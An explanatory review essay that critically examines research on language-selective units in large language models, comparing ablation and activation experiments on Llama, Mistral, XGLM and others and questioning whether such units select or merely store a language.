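A model usually keeps writing English when its English-selective units are switched off. When Gurgurov and colleagues switched off these units in Llama 3.1 8B and asked it 70 questions in English, it answered only a few in Spanish, French or Russian. They then switched off the units for more languages, one after another.

| Units switched off | Languages that then appeared |
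|---|---|
| English | Spanish, French and Russian, in a few cases |
| English and French | Mostly Russian, with some Italian, Spanish and Arabic |
| Also Spanish, Italian and Portuguese | Russian, Arabic and Chinese |
| Also German, Russian and Arabic | Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese |

Some answers stayed in English, Spanish or French even when the units for those languages were switched off. The pattern was similar in Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, though the order of the languages differed slightly.

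Gurgurov and colleagues take this as a sign of internal "fallback" mechanisms for choosing a language. But ordinary competition between tokens would also produce fallbacks. Suppose English words typically score 6, French words 4 and Russian words 3.5, and that ablating a language's units lowers its words' scores by 3. Ablating English leaves French on top, and ablating French as well leaves Russian on top. If Russian is also ablated, English returns because its reduced score of 3 is now the highest. This example produces both the fallbacks and the persistent English answers without any mechanism for choosing a language.

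The Thai and Vietnamese answers fit this account. The study had not selected or intervened on any units for those two languages. They appeared because the competing languages had become weaker.

"Switching off" the units also meant a stronger intervention here than in most ablation studies. Setting them to zero did not have the effect the researchers wanted, so they used −1 in Llama and −2.5 in Mistral Nemo, where even −2 was not enough. A negative value removes a unit's usual contribution and adds one in the opposite direction. The fallbacks therefore come from a mixture of ablation and steering away from a language, and the plain ablation, at zero, counts as a negative result.

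### Ablations that leave a coherent answer

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* did set units to zero, and it found that the output language changed in some cases. It selected two groups of units by where they move the running vector. The early group, in the first 20 of 32 layers, moves it towards a region shared by all languages and close to English. The late group, in the last 12 layers, moves it towards the region typical of one language, such as Italian. The researchers set the top 1,000 units (0.2% of the model's total) to zero in one group at a time and read 50 open-ended answers in each language.

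| Model | Early group off | Late group off |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Gibberish in every language | Often gibberish, sometimes a coherent answer in another language |
| Mistral 7B | Less fluent, with loops in Italian and shortened answers in Dutch | Less fluent, occasionally a coherent answer in another language |
| Aya Expanse 8B | Mostly coherent | Many repetitions, some answers in another language or in two at once |

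On a multilingual exam, ablating the early group reduced Llama's score to zero in Japanese, Korean and French, while ablating random units from the same layers hardly changed it. The early group is therefore necessary for answering at all. Only ablating the late group changed the output language. Both groups had 1,000 units, so the number of units removed cannot explain the difference.

The researchers did not count how often the language changed. They also read the Dutch, Korean and Italian answers with the help of machine translation, which can make clumsy text look fluent.

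In one of their examples, the prompt asked Mistral, in Italian, to write to a seller who had delivered damaged goods. The intact model replied in Italian as though it were the seller, apologising to the customer. With the late group ablated, it wrote the complaint, but in English. The ablated model followed the Italian request better than the intact one, so the ablation had not simply wrecked the model.

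Another example is less clear. When its late group for Korean was turned off, Aya wrote an answer that the paper describes as a mixture of Korean and Japanese. The supposedly Japanese words are in Chinese characters with Korean endings attached, and Korean writers used to write the same words in those characters. The script may have changed rather than the language, as when the Everest answer switched from Simplified to Traditional characters.

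The paper reports that the new language tended to be a close relative of the old one, as when Japanese changed to Chinese. But in another of its examples Japanese changed to English, which is not related to it. English is a likely replacement for some reason other than relatedness.

### English as what remains

A model's default language is the one it writes without being steered towards another, and for many models it is English. Tang and colleagues mention that Llama 2 tends to answer Chinese questions in English even without intervention. If ablating its Chinese-selective units makes it do so more often, the ablation has strengthened an existing tendency.

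The usual method of selecting units also leaves English almost untouched. These are the numbers that LAPE, the entropy score, selected in Llama 3.1 8B at two settings:

| Language | Lowest 1% of scores | Lowest 5% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 151 |
| French | 269 | 1,786 |
| Chinese | 681 | 2,286 |
| Tibetan | 1,492 | 5,687 |

LAPE identifies 24 times as many units for Tibetan as for English in Llama, but this doesn't show that Llama needs that many more for Tibetan. LAPE excludes units that are active on every language, so if Llama also uses its English units to process other languages, LAPE doesn't count them as English. Gurgurov and colleagues found some evidence of this sharing when they converted the vectors at each layer into words, as if that layer were the last. English words appeared early and persisted to the end, even on questions in other languages, while words in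 the question's language emerged mainly in layers 25 to 30 of 32.

Zeroing the Chinese-selective units weakens Chinese and leaves nearly all of the model's English in place. If the model then produces English, that may be only because English is what remains. The transfer-neuron experiment has the same asymmetry by design, because it treats the English region as the shared one and so defines no late group for English. Without the units that carry the vector from that region to Italian, the vector stays closer to where English text would put it. Although Dutch is more closely related to English than Italian is, it did not benefit in the same way, perhaps because its late group overlaps heavily with the Italian one. In Llama, the two groups share about half of their units.

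*Neural FOXP2* (2026) argues from interventions on learned sparse features that the English default behaves like a small, localized control circuit and is not merely a diffuse result of unbalanced training data. If so, the default might itself depend on something like a selector, but researchers would not find it by ablating the units selective for Chinese.

### Raising units to a language's level

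Activation experiments avoid much of this difficulty, because a default cannot explain why a model starts writing German when someone activates its German units. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, tested this on models given no prompt. They collected 500 texts in each of six languages and ranked units by how well their average activity on a text predicted whether it was in the target language. They selected the 1,000 units whose high activity best predicted the target language and the 1,000 whose low activity best predicted it. They then fixed all 2,000 at their median values on texts in that language and generated 100 texts. The table gives the percentage in the target language before and after the intervention, for a small multilingual model from Meta and for Llama 2.

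| Target | XGLM-564M | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 40 → 89 | 83 → 89 |
| German | 0 → 95 | 0 → 23 |
| French | 0 → 90 | 2 → 7 |
| Spanish | 2 → 78 | 1 → 35 |
| Chinese | 7 → 79 | 0 → 50 |
| Japanese | 7 → 99 | 1 → 10 |
| Average | 9.3 → 88.3 | 14.5 → 35.7 |

In XGLM, these units are nearly sufficient to produce the language. The effect is much weaker in Llama 2, and including English inflates the average. Across the other five languages, the share rose from 0.8% to 25%.

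Two differences between the models could explain the gap. Llama 2's training text was about 90% English, against 49% for XGLM, so English competed more strongly with the other languages. The intervention also set a smaller share of Llama 2's units. By Kojima and colleagues' broad definition of a unit, 2,000 units are 0.15% of the total in Llama 2 and 0.9% in XGLM. Setting more units would not easily close the gap, because in XGLM the share of the target language generally rose only until they were setting between 1,000 and 10,000 units from each end of the ranking, after which the text deteriorated and eventually collapsed.

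In a version of BLOOM, fixing only the 1,000 units whose high activity marks Chinese lowered the share of Chinese texts from 6% to 1%, while fixing only the 1,000 whose low activity marks it raised the share to 89%. Looking only for units that are active on Chinese would therefore have missed the ones that increase Chinese output, at least in that model.

A language identifier can also classify a text as the target language even when the text is poor. For example, one of the Spanish texts that Kojima and colleagues print is a list of South American countries that includes Paraguay three times.

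They also tested whether the models kept the content when they switched language, by asking for translations from English into "a target language" without naming one. With the German units set, Llama 2 7B answered in German 66% of the time, up from zero. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 2.6 to 17.7. XGLM had switched language more readily than Llama 2 without a prompt, but in this test it produced German 38% of the time and had a BLEU score of zero, often writing just the word "Deutsch".

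Llama 2's translations also got worse. When the prompt explicitly asked for German, the intact model wrote German in 96% of cases and scored 32.8. Setting the German units as well raised the share to 99% but lowered the score by about a quarter, to 24.4. Almost all of the answers were in German either way, so the loss must come mostly from worse translations. Control of the output language requires preserving translation quality, which this intervention did not do.

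### Working with the prompt and against it

Llama 2 tends to answer Chinese questions in English, and Tang and colleagues propose correcting this by activating the units selective for Chinese. The model can already write Chinese, and a Chinese question already makes a Chinese answer more likely, so the activation would only have to overcome the remaining preference for English. Raising the scores of Chinese words would be enough to do that, whether or not the units normally control the output language.

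It is harder to override a prompt that names the output language. When Kojima and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B for a German translation and set the units for French, 3% of the answers were in French. With the Spanish units set, 1% were in Spanish. They suggest that naming a language activates that language's units, which then offset the intervention. Chinese was an exception. When they set the Chinese units and asked for Japanese, 96% of the answers were in Chinese, perhaps because the two languages share many units in this model.

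Gurgurov and colleagues made overriding the prompt the whole test. They translated six short questions, such as "What is your name?" and "Where are you from?", into 21 languages, and tried to force Llama 3.1 8B to answer each one in every target language. They did not fix the units at a target value. Instead they added each unit's average activity on the target language, $b_i$, to whatever activity $a_i$ it had:

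$$a_i \leftarrow a_i + b_i$$

In half the trials, the researchers also set the units for the question's language to zero. The table gives the percentage of answers in the target language.

| Share of units counted as selective | Activation only | Activation and ablation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.5 | 42.3 | 11.8 |
| 3% | 40.7 | 52.3 | 11.7 |
| 5% | 43.3 | 55.4 | 12.1 |

The difference of about 12 percentage points is what ablation adds when the target language is already active. It hardly depends on the number of units. Fixing the target units at a value, instead of adding to them, gave a difference of about 10 points at the 5% setting. The test had no condition with ablation alone, so the difference doesn't measure what ablation would achieve on its own.

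That missing success rate can be at most 5%. The model always chose its most probable token, so zeroing the German units would produce one fixed answer to each German question, and that answer can match only one of the 20 other languages. If the separate effects of activation and ablation added up, the combined rate at the 5% setting could not exceed about 48%. The actual rate was 55.4%, so at least 7 of the 12 points come from combining the two. Ablation seems to help mainly by weakening the question's language enough for the activated language to overtake it.

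This is better evidence than a rise in perplexity that units selective for the question's language help keep the answer in that language. We still can't tell whether these units select the output language or store knowledge of it, since damage to either could make the model answer in another language. The comparison also did not include zeroing random units, so some of the 12 points may come from general disruption to the model.

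The six questions also limit what the success rates show. They call for answers of only a few words, too short to show whether the model would stay in the new language for a page. They also have no correct answers, so the test cannot show whether the interventions preserved the content. In the examples, the content seems to change with the language. When the model was asked in Russian where it was from and forced into German, it said it came from Germany. When it was asked its name in French and forced into Korean, it gave the Korean name Kim Min-su. Nearly half of the attempts failed even with both interventions, most often for languages that were probably rare in the training data.

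### When the user has already asked for the language

Most people use instruction-tuned models, which they can simply ask to answer in a particular language. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, applied Kojima and colleagues' method to four such models in six languages. Their prompts named the target language, and they tested whether activating that language's units would reduce the answers that still came out in the wrong language.

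On average it barely did. The paper puts the reduction at 0.83%. (A plain average of the 48 results it lists is nearer 2.5 percentage points, which is still small.) The average hides large effects in both directions:

| Model and task | Wrong language before | Wrong language after |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, Japanese questions | 72% | 25% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B, Japanese summaries | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B, Chinese summaries | 18% | 31% |
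| BLOOMZ, Indonesian summaries | 13% | 34% |

Xie and colleagues examined token probabilities to find out why so many answers didn't change. In Llama 2 Chat 7B's Japanese summaries, the intervention usually made Japanese tokens more probable, but often not enough to make them the most probable. Since the model always wrote the most probable token, these increases didn't change the output. A failure to change the language therefore doesn't show that the units have no influence on it, and a success may mean only that the target language's tokens were already close to being the most probable.

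They also compared the meaning of each answer with a reference before and after the intervention. In Llama 3 8B's answers to Japanese questions, the language changed in 16% of cases, but the match in meaning got clearly better or worse in 37%. So many answers must have changed in content but stayed in the same language, whereas a pure language switch would change the language and preserve the content.

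### Do the interventions make a model better at its task?

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested whether activating a language's units would improve a model's performance in that language. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on a task in English, then tested them in other languages with the units for the test language set to various fixed values. The tasks were XNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and XQuAD, in which it finds the words in a passage that answer a question.

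Mondal and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Setting the LAPE units to their average level changed Llama's accuracy on the first task from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese and from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu. On the second task, it reduced the share of Chinese answers that matched exactly from 56% to 10%. Using units selected by another method raised this share to 61%, but lowered the scores for Hindi and Vietnamese. Training only the selected units did not help either. They suspect that the units also contribute to the task, and that fixing their values destroys this contribution.

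Unlike Mondal and colleagues, Gurgurov and colleagues report that activating a language's units in the same two models typically improved translation, question answering and reading comprehension, with translation scores rising by up to 10%. They attribute the disagreement to testing more languages, adding to the units' activity instead of replacing it, and using models with no training on the task.

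The second reason is plausible, since adding also worked better than replacing in their own language-forcing test. The first cannot explain why the results differ for the same language on the same task. The third probably matters most, because it gave the two studies very different starting points. XNLI has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%. Mondal and colleagues' Llama scored 70% in Urdu after its English training, while Gurgurov and colleagues' Llama, which had no such training, scored 13%. A score that far below guessing suggests that many of its answers were not among the three options. Anything that led it to give one of those options would then have looked like an improvement in Urdu.

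Activating nearly any language's units improved performance in Hindi and Urdu, even though the study had not selected any units for Urdu. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the units have several overlapping functions. That may be right, but if so, the improvement is not evidence that a language's own units helped.

Neither set of scores shows whether the units determine the output language. On XNLI the model only picks a label, so it does not have to choose a language. Translation scores depend on both the output language and the quality of the translation, and a model that had been switching into English would score higher simply by staying in French.

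## Is a unit that responds to one language needed for that language?

Image-recognition researchers faced a similar question before anyone searched for language-selective units. Many units in their networks were active mainly on one class of picture, such as dogs, and it was tempting to assume that a network needed those units to recognise dogs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by giving every unit a selectivity score:

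$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activity on the class where it is most active, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average over the other classes. A score of 0 means the unit is equally active on every class, and 1 means it is active on only one. They then ablated the units one at a time and measured how much worse the network classified new images.

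A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage ablating it caused. In a network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. In a network that classified small photographs, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to cause less damage. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

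One possible reason is that the formula, like the LAPE score, ignores the overall level of activity, so a barely active unit can score as high as a very active one. It also ignores the weights that connect the unit to the next layer. A unit can therefore be extremely selective and have almost no influence.

### Important for what?

Morcos and colleagues measured the damage over all classes together, which can hide damage to one of them. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class in 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

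For more than half the units in the same layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. This alone is weak evidence of specialisation, because almost any lesion will cause a large drop in the worst-affected of 365 classes. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, each a mixture of many units, and these removals damaged individual classes less. They then predicted which class each unit's removal would hurt most, using only the unit's selectivity for each class. The prediction was right 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a random guess.

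Selectivity is thus much better at predicting what a unit matters for than how much it matters. The 2018 result does not refute Tang and colleagues' findings, because they measured the damage to each language separately. But it does mean that we can't assume a very selective unit is important without testing it.

Later work complicated both findings. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablating one unit can be misleading if other units are redundant with it, since removing any one of them may have little effect on the network. This is less of a problem for language studies, which usually ablate hundreds or thousands of units at once.

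Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity while a network was learning, rather than ablating units. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks did not need selective units, and learning them sometimes made a network worse. However, a network that could have worked without selective units may still depend on the ones it has.

Selective units may also be left over from an earlier stage of training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity in the early and middle layers rises sharply during the first few passes through the data and then falls. Ablating selective units did much more damage during that period than later. If language models develop in the same way, some of their Chinese-selective units could now do very little.

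### Choosing units by their contribution

In January 2026 Yifan Le and Yunliang Li proposed *CRANE* as a way of finding language-specific units without relying on activity. They start from the model's output score and work backwards, dividing the score at each layer among the units that contributed to it. The total, called relevance, stays the same from layer to layer:

$$\sum R^{(l)} = \sum R^{(l-1)}$$

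A unit's relevance on a text therefore estimates how much it contributed to the output. For each language, Le and Li collect a unit's relevance $R_n$ over many texts and compute the kurtosis of these values:

$$\text{kurtosis}(R_n) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R_n - \mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the values and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when most values are close together and a few are extreme. A unit is a candidate for Chinese if its kurtosis is high on Chinese texts and low on texts in the other languages.

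This step discards much of what relevance was meant to measure, because kurtosis ignores the size of a unit's contribution, just as the selectivity score for images ignores the overall level of activity. A unit that contributes a fixed amount to half of all Chinese texts and nothing to the rest has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. A unit that contributes a fixed amount to only 1% of Chinese texts has a kurtosis of 98, however small that amount is. Le and Li describe the step as a way of finding candidates, and rely on ablation to show that the model depends on them.

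They zero the candidates for a language $\ell$ and summarise the result in a score called LangSpec-F1. Let $S_\ell$ be the intact model's accuracy in that language and $\Delta_\ell$ the loss of accuracy, with any gain counted as zero. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score combines two quantities:

$$P = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{\Delta_\ell + \max_{\ell' \neq \ell} \Delta_{\ell'}} \qquad R = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{S_\ell} \qquad \text{LangSpec-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

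$P$ is high when the chosen language loses much more accuracy than any other, and $R$ is high when the chosen language loses a large share of its accuracy.

Le and Li tested Llama 2 7B in three languages, using a different multiple-choice test for each. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects in English, C-Eval covers the same in Chinese, and Belebele tests reading comprehension, here in Vietnamese. They compared their own units with LAPE's and with random sets of the same size. The table gives accuracy in percent.

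| Units zeroed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | – |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.000 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.078 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.475 |
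| Random, English-sized | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.127 |
| Random, Chinese-sized | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.153 |
| Random, Vietnamese-sized | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.060 |

Zeroing the LAPE units for a language hardly changed the model's score in that language. Chinese lost 0.6 points, English lost almost nothing, and Vietnamese gained a point. Zeroing random sets of units hurt performance more in all three languages, probably because those sets include units that the model uses for every language, which LAPE excludes. For this model and these tests, Le and Li are right that units can be active mainly on one language without being needed for it.

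### Are CRANE's own units specific?

The Chinese result contradicts Le and Li's conclusion that their method consistently beats both LAPE and random ablation. Zeroing the Chinese units lowered Chinese by 1.6 points, English by 2.1 and Vietnamese by 3.8, so Chinese fell least. The score of 0.078 is about half that of the random set.

The other two results look better than they are because the raw scores include lucky guesses. All three tests offer four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%. The next table shows how much of the intact model's advantage over guessing each ablation removed.

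| CRANE units zeroed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% | 69% | 75% |
| Chinese | 10% | 16% | 31% |
| Vietnamese | 51% | 67% | 122% |

English lost the smallest share and Vietnamese the largest after every ablation, including the ablation of English-selective units. This pattern is consistent with a resource artefact, in which the same language fails first whichever units the experimenter removes.

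Comparing the ablations on the same language is a fairer test. Zeroing the English units and zeroing the Vietnamese units had practically the same effect on English and on Chinese. On Vietnamese, though, the Vietnamese ablation was clearly worse. It left 201 correct answers out of 900, compared with 253 after the English ablation and about 225 expected from guessing. (A model that guessed would fall as low as 201 in roughly one test in thirty, so the figure of 122% probably just means that nothing was left.)

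That is the best evidence in the study for units that serve one language, but only the Vietnamese test was a reading test, so the design confounds language with task. Units that help the model find an answer in a passage would look like Vietnamese units, even if the model also used them to read English. Belebele exists in English and Chinese too, so the study could have avoided this confound by using it for all three languages.

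General damage can also produce a high score. If an ablation left the model only able to guess on all three tests, English would lose 20.8 points, more than Vietnamese (12.2) or Chinese (9.7), because it started highest. As an English ablation, this would score 0.53, higher than any of CRANE's scores on these tests.

Le and Li also had GPT-4o rate the model's answers to open questions from 1 to 10. Zeroing the English units lowered the ratings most in all three languages. Ratings of the Chinese answers fell from 2.37 to 1.24, but to 1.47 when the Chinese units were zeroed. Ratings of the Vietnamese answers fell from 1.93 to 1.53, but to 1.71 when the Vietnamese units were zeroed. The intact model's ratings were already close to the bottom of the scale, which left little room for differences.

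Ratings had more room to fall in the chat version of the model, where Le and Li zeroed the same units without selecting new ones. Before ablation, the ratings were 7.99 for English, 6.83 for Chinese and 7.01 for Vietnamese. The Vietnamese ablation lowered the Vietnamese rating by 2.1 points and the English rating by only 0.1. The English ablation lowered Vietnamese by 3.8 points, English by 2.0 and Chinese by 2.4. One shared capacity could explain both results if the Vietnamese ablation reduced it slightly and the English ablation reduced it a lot, so the Vietnamese result is not clear evidence of a dissociation.

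CRANE seems to find units that matter, since zeroing the English and Vietnamese sets did far more damage than zeroing random ones. There is much less evidence that each set matters specifically for its own language. The multiple-choice tests also cannot show which language the model would write in.

### Why Tang and colleagues found more damage

Tang and colleagues found that zeroing LAPE units impaired the model in the corresponding language, while Le and Li found almost no effect. Both findings can be right because the experiments differed in at least three ways.

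The first difference is what they measured. Perplexity rises whenever the right token becomes less probable, but multiple-choice accuracy changes only if a different answer becomes the most probable. If an ablation halves the probability of all four answers, the model still picks the same one. Tang and colleagues included the 7B model in their perplexity tests, so the same ablation could have raised its perplexity without changing its accuracy.

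They also compared more languages, and a neuron's LAPE score depends on which languages are included. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of tokens in English, French and Spanish, and on 3% in Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Indonesian. Across all seven languages, it scores 1.35 out of a maximum of 1.95, so it is not especially selective. Across only English, Chinese and Vietnamese, it scores 0.37 out of 1.10 and appears selective for English. If Le and Li calculated LAPE over their three languages only, they may have zeroed many such units.

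The third difference is model size. When Tang and colleagues zeroed the Chinese units in the 70B model, the average rating of its Chinese answers fell sharply. When Le and Li did the same in the 7B model, the rating rose from 2.37 to 2.67. Larger models may depend more on these units, or the 7B model's answers may have been too poor to get much worse.

In a newer model, LAPE units do affect accuracy. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tested Llama 3.1 8B on Belebele in seven languages, replacing the units' activity with an average from the other languages. Accuracy fell by 2.75 points in the target language and 0.07 points in the others. The intact model scored 47%, so it lost about an eighth of its advantage over guessing in the target language.

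Even there, the model seems to need some of the LAPE units for one language but hardly needs most of them. The researchers split these units by whether their own method had also selected them. Replacing the activity of the 989 units that both methods selected raised perplexity in the target language by about 30% on average. Replacing the activity of the 3,598 units that only LAPE selected raised it by about 11%, which makes their effect per unit roughly nine times smaller.

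Choosing units by their contribution can also reverse the conclusion about which language has its own units. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, ranked units in 17 models by each unit's activity times the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the loss would change if the unit's activity changed. They zeroed the top units for Chinese or English and measured the loss on 44 sentences in each language. Zeroing the Chinese units harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, while zeroing the English units harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five.

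They then repeated the experiment in nine models, ranking units by how much their activity differed between the languages. This time, the English units were specific to English in seven models, and the Chinese units to Chinese in seven. A likely reason is that the units that contribute most to English also contribute to Chinese, as CRANE's English units appear to. Ranking by the difference in activity tends to leave such units out.

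Wu and colleagues also report that a combined test is positive in all 17 models. The test adds the extra harm to Chinese from zeroing the Chinese units to the extra harm to English from zeroing the English units. But the sum can be positive even when the second figure is negative, as in Llama 3.1 70B, where the two figures were +8.8 and −4.2. In that model, zeroing the English units harmed Chinese more than English.

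### Language or script?

If activity is a poor guide to whether a unit is needed, it may still show what the unit responds to. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues asked whether LAPE units respond to a language or only to its script. They transliterated sentences from languages such as Hindi and Chinese into the Latin alphabet, keeping the words and their order the same. They then selected units separately for the native and romanised versions and measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either.

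The similarity was typically below 0.3, and similarity with the English units was close to zero. Romanised Hindi therefore activated different units from both ordinary Hindi and English. The pattern persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. These models could translate the romanised text fairly well, so they had not simply failed to understand it.

Verma and colleagues call the sets nearly disjoint, which is a little strong for the upper end of that range, because two sets of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of 0.3 share 46% of their units. Still, a unit that represented Hindi as a language should not depend on the alphabet, and most of these units did.

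Shuffling the words of each sentence had a much smaller effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Thai and Korean, the similarity between the units for normal and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7. Shuffling destroys most of the grammar but keeps the words, so the units seem to respond mainly to which tokens are present. LAPE also finds separate units for French and Indonesian, which share an alphabet, so the units must respond to more than script. Frequent words and letter sequences could distinguish these two languages.

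This explains some earlier results, such as the Everest answer that switched to Traditional characters and the neurons that Chinese shares with Japanese. It does not rule out a selector among these units. A model writing Hindi has to choose a script as well as a language, so whatever makes that choice might differ between Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, and Latin letters.

Verma and colleagues next tested which units matter for generating text. In Llama 3.2 1B, they divided each language's units into those that remained selected after a change to the text and those selected only for the original text. For the romanisation sets, they replaced each unit's activity on Hindi with its average on English, or the reverse. For the word-order sets, they set the activity to zero. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the intact model's, with the figure for a matched random set in brackets.

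| Units changed | Intervention | Hindi | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both native and romanised sets | Other language's average | 1.05 (0.98) | 0.95 (0.99) |
| In the native set only | Other language's average | 0.31 (0.97) | 1.50 (0.96) |
| In both normal and shuffled sets | Zero | 2.79 (1.06) | 1.12 (0.95) |
| In the normal set only | Zero | 1.08 (0.95) | 0.96 (1.04) |

According to the paper's summary, generation depends most on units that remain stable when the script or word order changes. The word-order results fit this, but the romanisation results contradict it, since ablating the stable units had little effect and ablating the units tied to the native script had a large one.

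The sizes of the sets could explain both results. If two sets are equally large, their shared part is larger than either remainder whenever their Jaccard similarity is above one third. For Hindi, the similarity between the sets for normal and shuffled text is probably above one third, while the similarity between those for native and romanised text is below it. The larger effect in both experiments therefore probably came from changing the larger set. Each random control matches only the size of its own set, so the controls do not make the stable and unstable sets comparable.

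The figure of 0.31 needs explaining, because damage should raise perplexity. Verma and colleagues found that the model had switched from Hindi to fluent English. This switch could lower perplexity only if they scored the model's own output, since a model that has switched to English should predict existing Hindi text worse. Whichever text they scored, changing units tied to Devanagari changed the output language while the text remained fluent, which is closer to selection than anything in the CRANE experiments. But setting the units to their English averages may have pushed the model towards English as well as removing its support for Hindi. In another model, Llama 3 8B, the same kind of intervention on the native-script Hindi units raised perplexity to 7.74 times its normal level, which looks more like damage.

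Zeroing the units that survived shuffling also made the model switch languages abruptly, but it produced words that mixed two scripts as well. A damaged store could easily cause both effects.

### When a domain has units of its own

Armstrong and colleagues could selectively damage individual languages in a model, but not individual academic subjects. This suggests that selectivity and need coincide for languages but not for academic subjects. A simple classifier could still identify the subject from the model's activity more than 85% of the time, so a subject can be identifiable from activity even when no set of units can be removed to damage that subject alone.

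The study measured selectivity as a neuron's share of activity on each of four domains, so a neuron with no preference has a share of 25% for each. When the domains were academic subjects, 99% of neurons had all four shares below 39%. When the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had a share above 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that such units form only where different kinds of training text use mostly different tokens. Chinese and Spanish texts have few tokens in common, so training on one mostly changes weights that the other does not use, whereas biology and physics questions in English share most of their tokens, so training on either changes many of the same weights. This fits the results on romanisation and shuffling, where the selected units also depended on the tokens. However, they inferred this explanation from three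 already trained models. To test it, they would need to train models on the same material with and without separate tokens for each subject.

They also report that the sets of neurons for different languages hardly overlapped, with a Jaccard similarity of at most 0.003. Because a neuron's shares must sum to one, few neurons can rank near the top for two languages at once, so the low overlap is weaker evidence of separate parts than it seems. The sets for academic subjects also barely overlapped, with a similarity of at most 0.016, but removing those neurons had no comparable selective effect.

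The damage to Chinese was nevertheless severe. In Mistral 7B, zeroing the 0.5% of neurons most selective for Chinese raised the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, by 6.1. Zeroing 5% raised it by 9.0, after which it levelled off, probably because the model had little ability left to predict Chinese. Picking at random from the model's vocabulary of 32,768 tokens would give a loss of 10.4.

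Most of the Spanish and Chinese neurons were in the final layers, where the model prepares to score its tokens, while those for English and code were spread more evenly. A store of Chinese words would be expected in the final layers, but a selector that raises the scores of all Chinese tokens together could also be there. Zeroing either one would make the model much worse at predicting Chinese text.

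## How can switching units off mislead?

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, zeroed a small set of weights in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, chosen because they mattered for English, Chinese and French alike. The model's perplexity on a standard English test rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Its vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so giving every token equal probability, which requires no knowledge of language, would have produced a perplexity of about 152,000. Lost knowledge alone therefore can't explain a score 25 times worse than that. The damaged model must have given high probabilities to wrong tokens.

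Ablating units can harm a model's performance in a language for reasons that have little to do with what those units contributed. It can also do no visible harm even when the units contribute a great deal, because other parts of the model compensate.

### What to put in a unit's place

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's activity can harm a model. Deletion removes information about the text that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts false information. Later layers may then respond as they would to a different text, or they may receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

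Suppose a unit's activity is about 3 on French text and about 1 on English text, and never falls below 0.5. Setting it to zero removes the difference between French and English, but it also gives later layers a value that never occurred in training. If the model's French then becomes incoherent, the abnormal input may be the reason.

Researchers commonly use zero, the component's mean activity over some set of texts, or a resampled value, which is its activity on another text picked at random. Li and Janson add a fourth option, the constant that does the least damage. None of these values depends on the text that the model is reading, so they all delete the same information. Write $g(a)$ for the damage from fixing the component at $a$. If a method draws its value $A$ at random, its average damage is

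$$\mathbb{E}[g(A)] \ge \min_a g(a)$$

and anything above the minimum must come from spoofing.

Li and Janson measured the gap in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. In their test sentences, Mary and John go to the store and Mary gives the apple to someone, and the model should supply "John". They ablated attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks one at a time.

| Replacement value | Damage from the best constant, as a share of the damage from this value (median) |
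|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% |
| Resampled | 17.7% |
| Mean | 33.0% |

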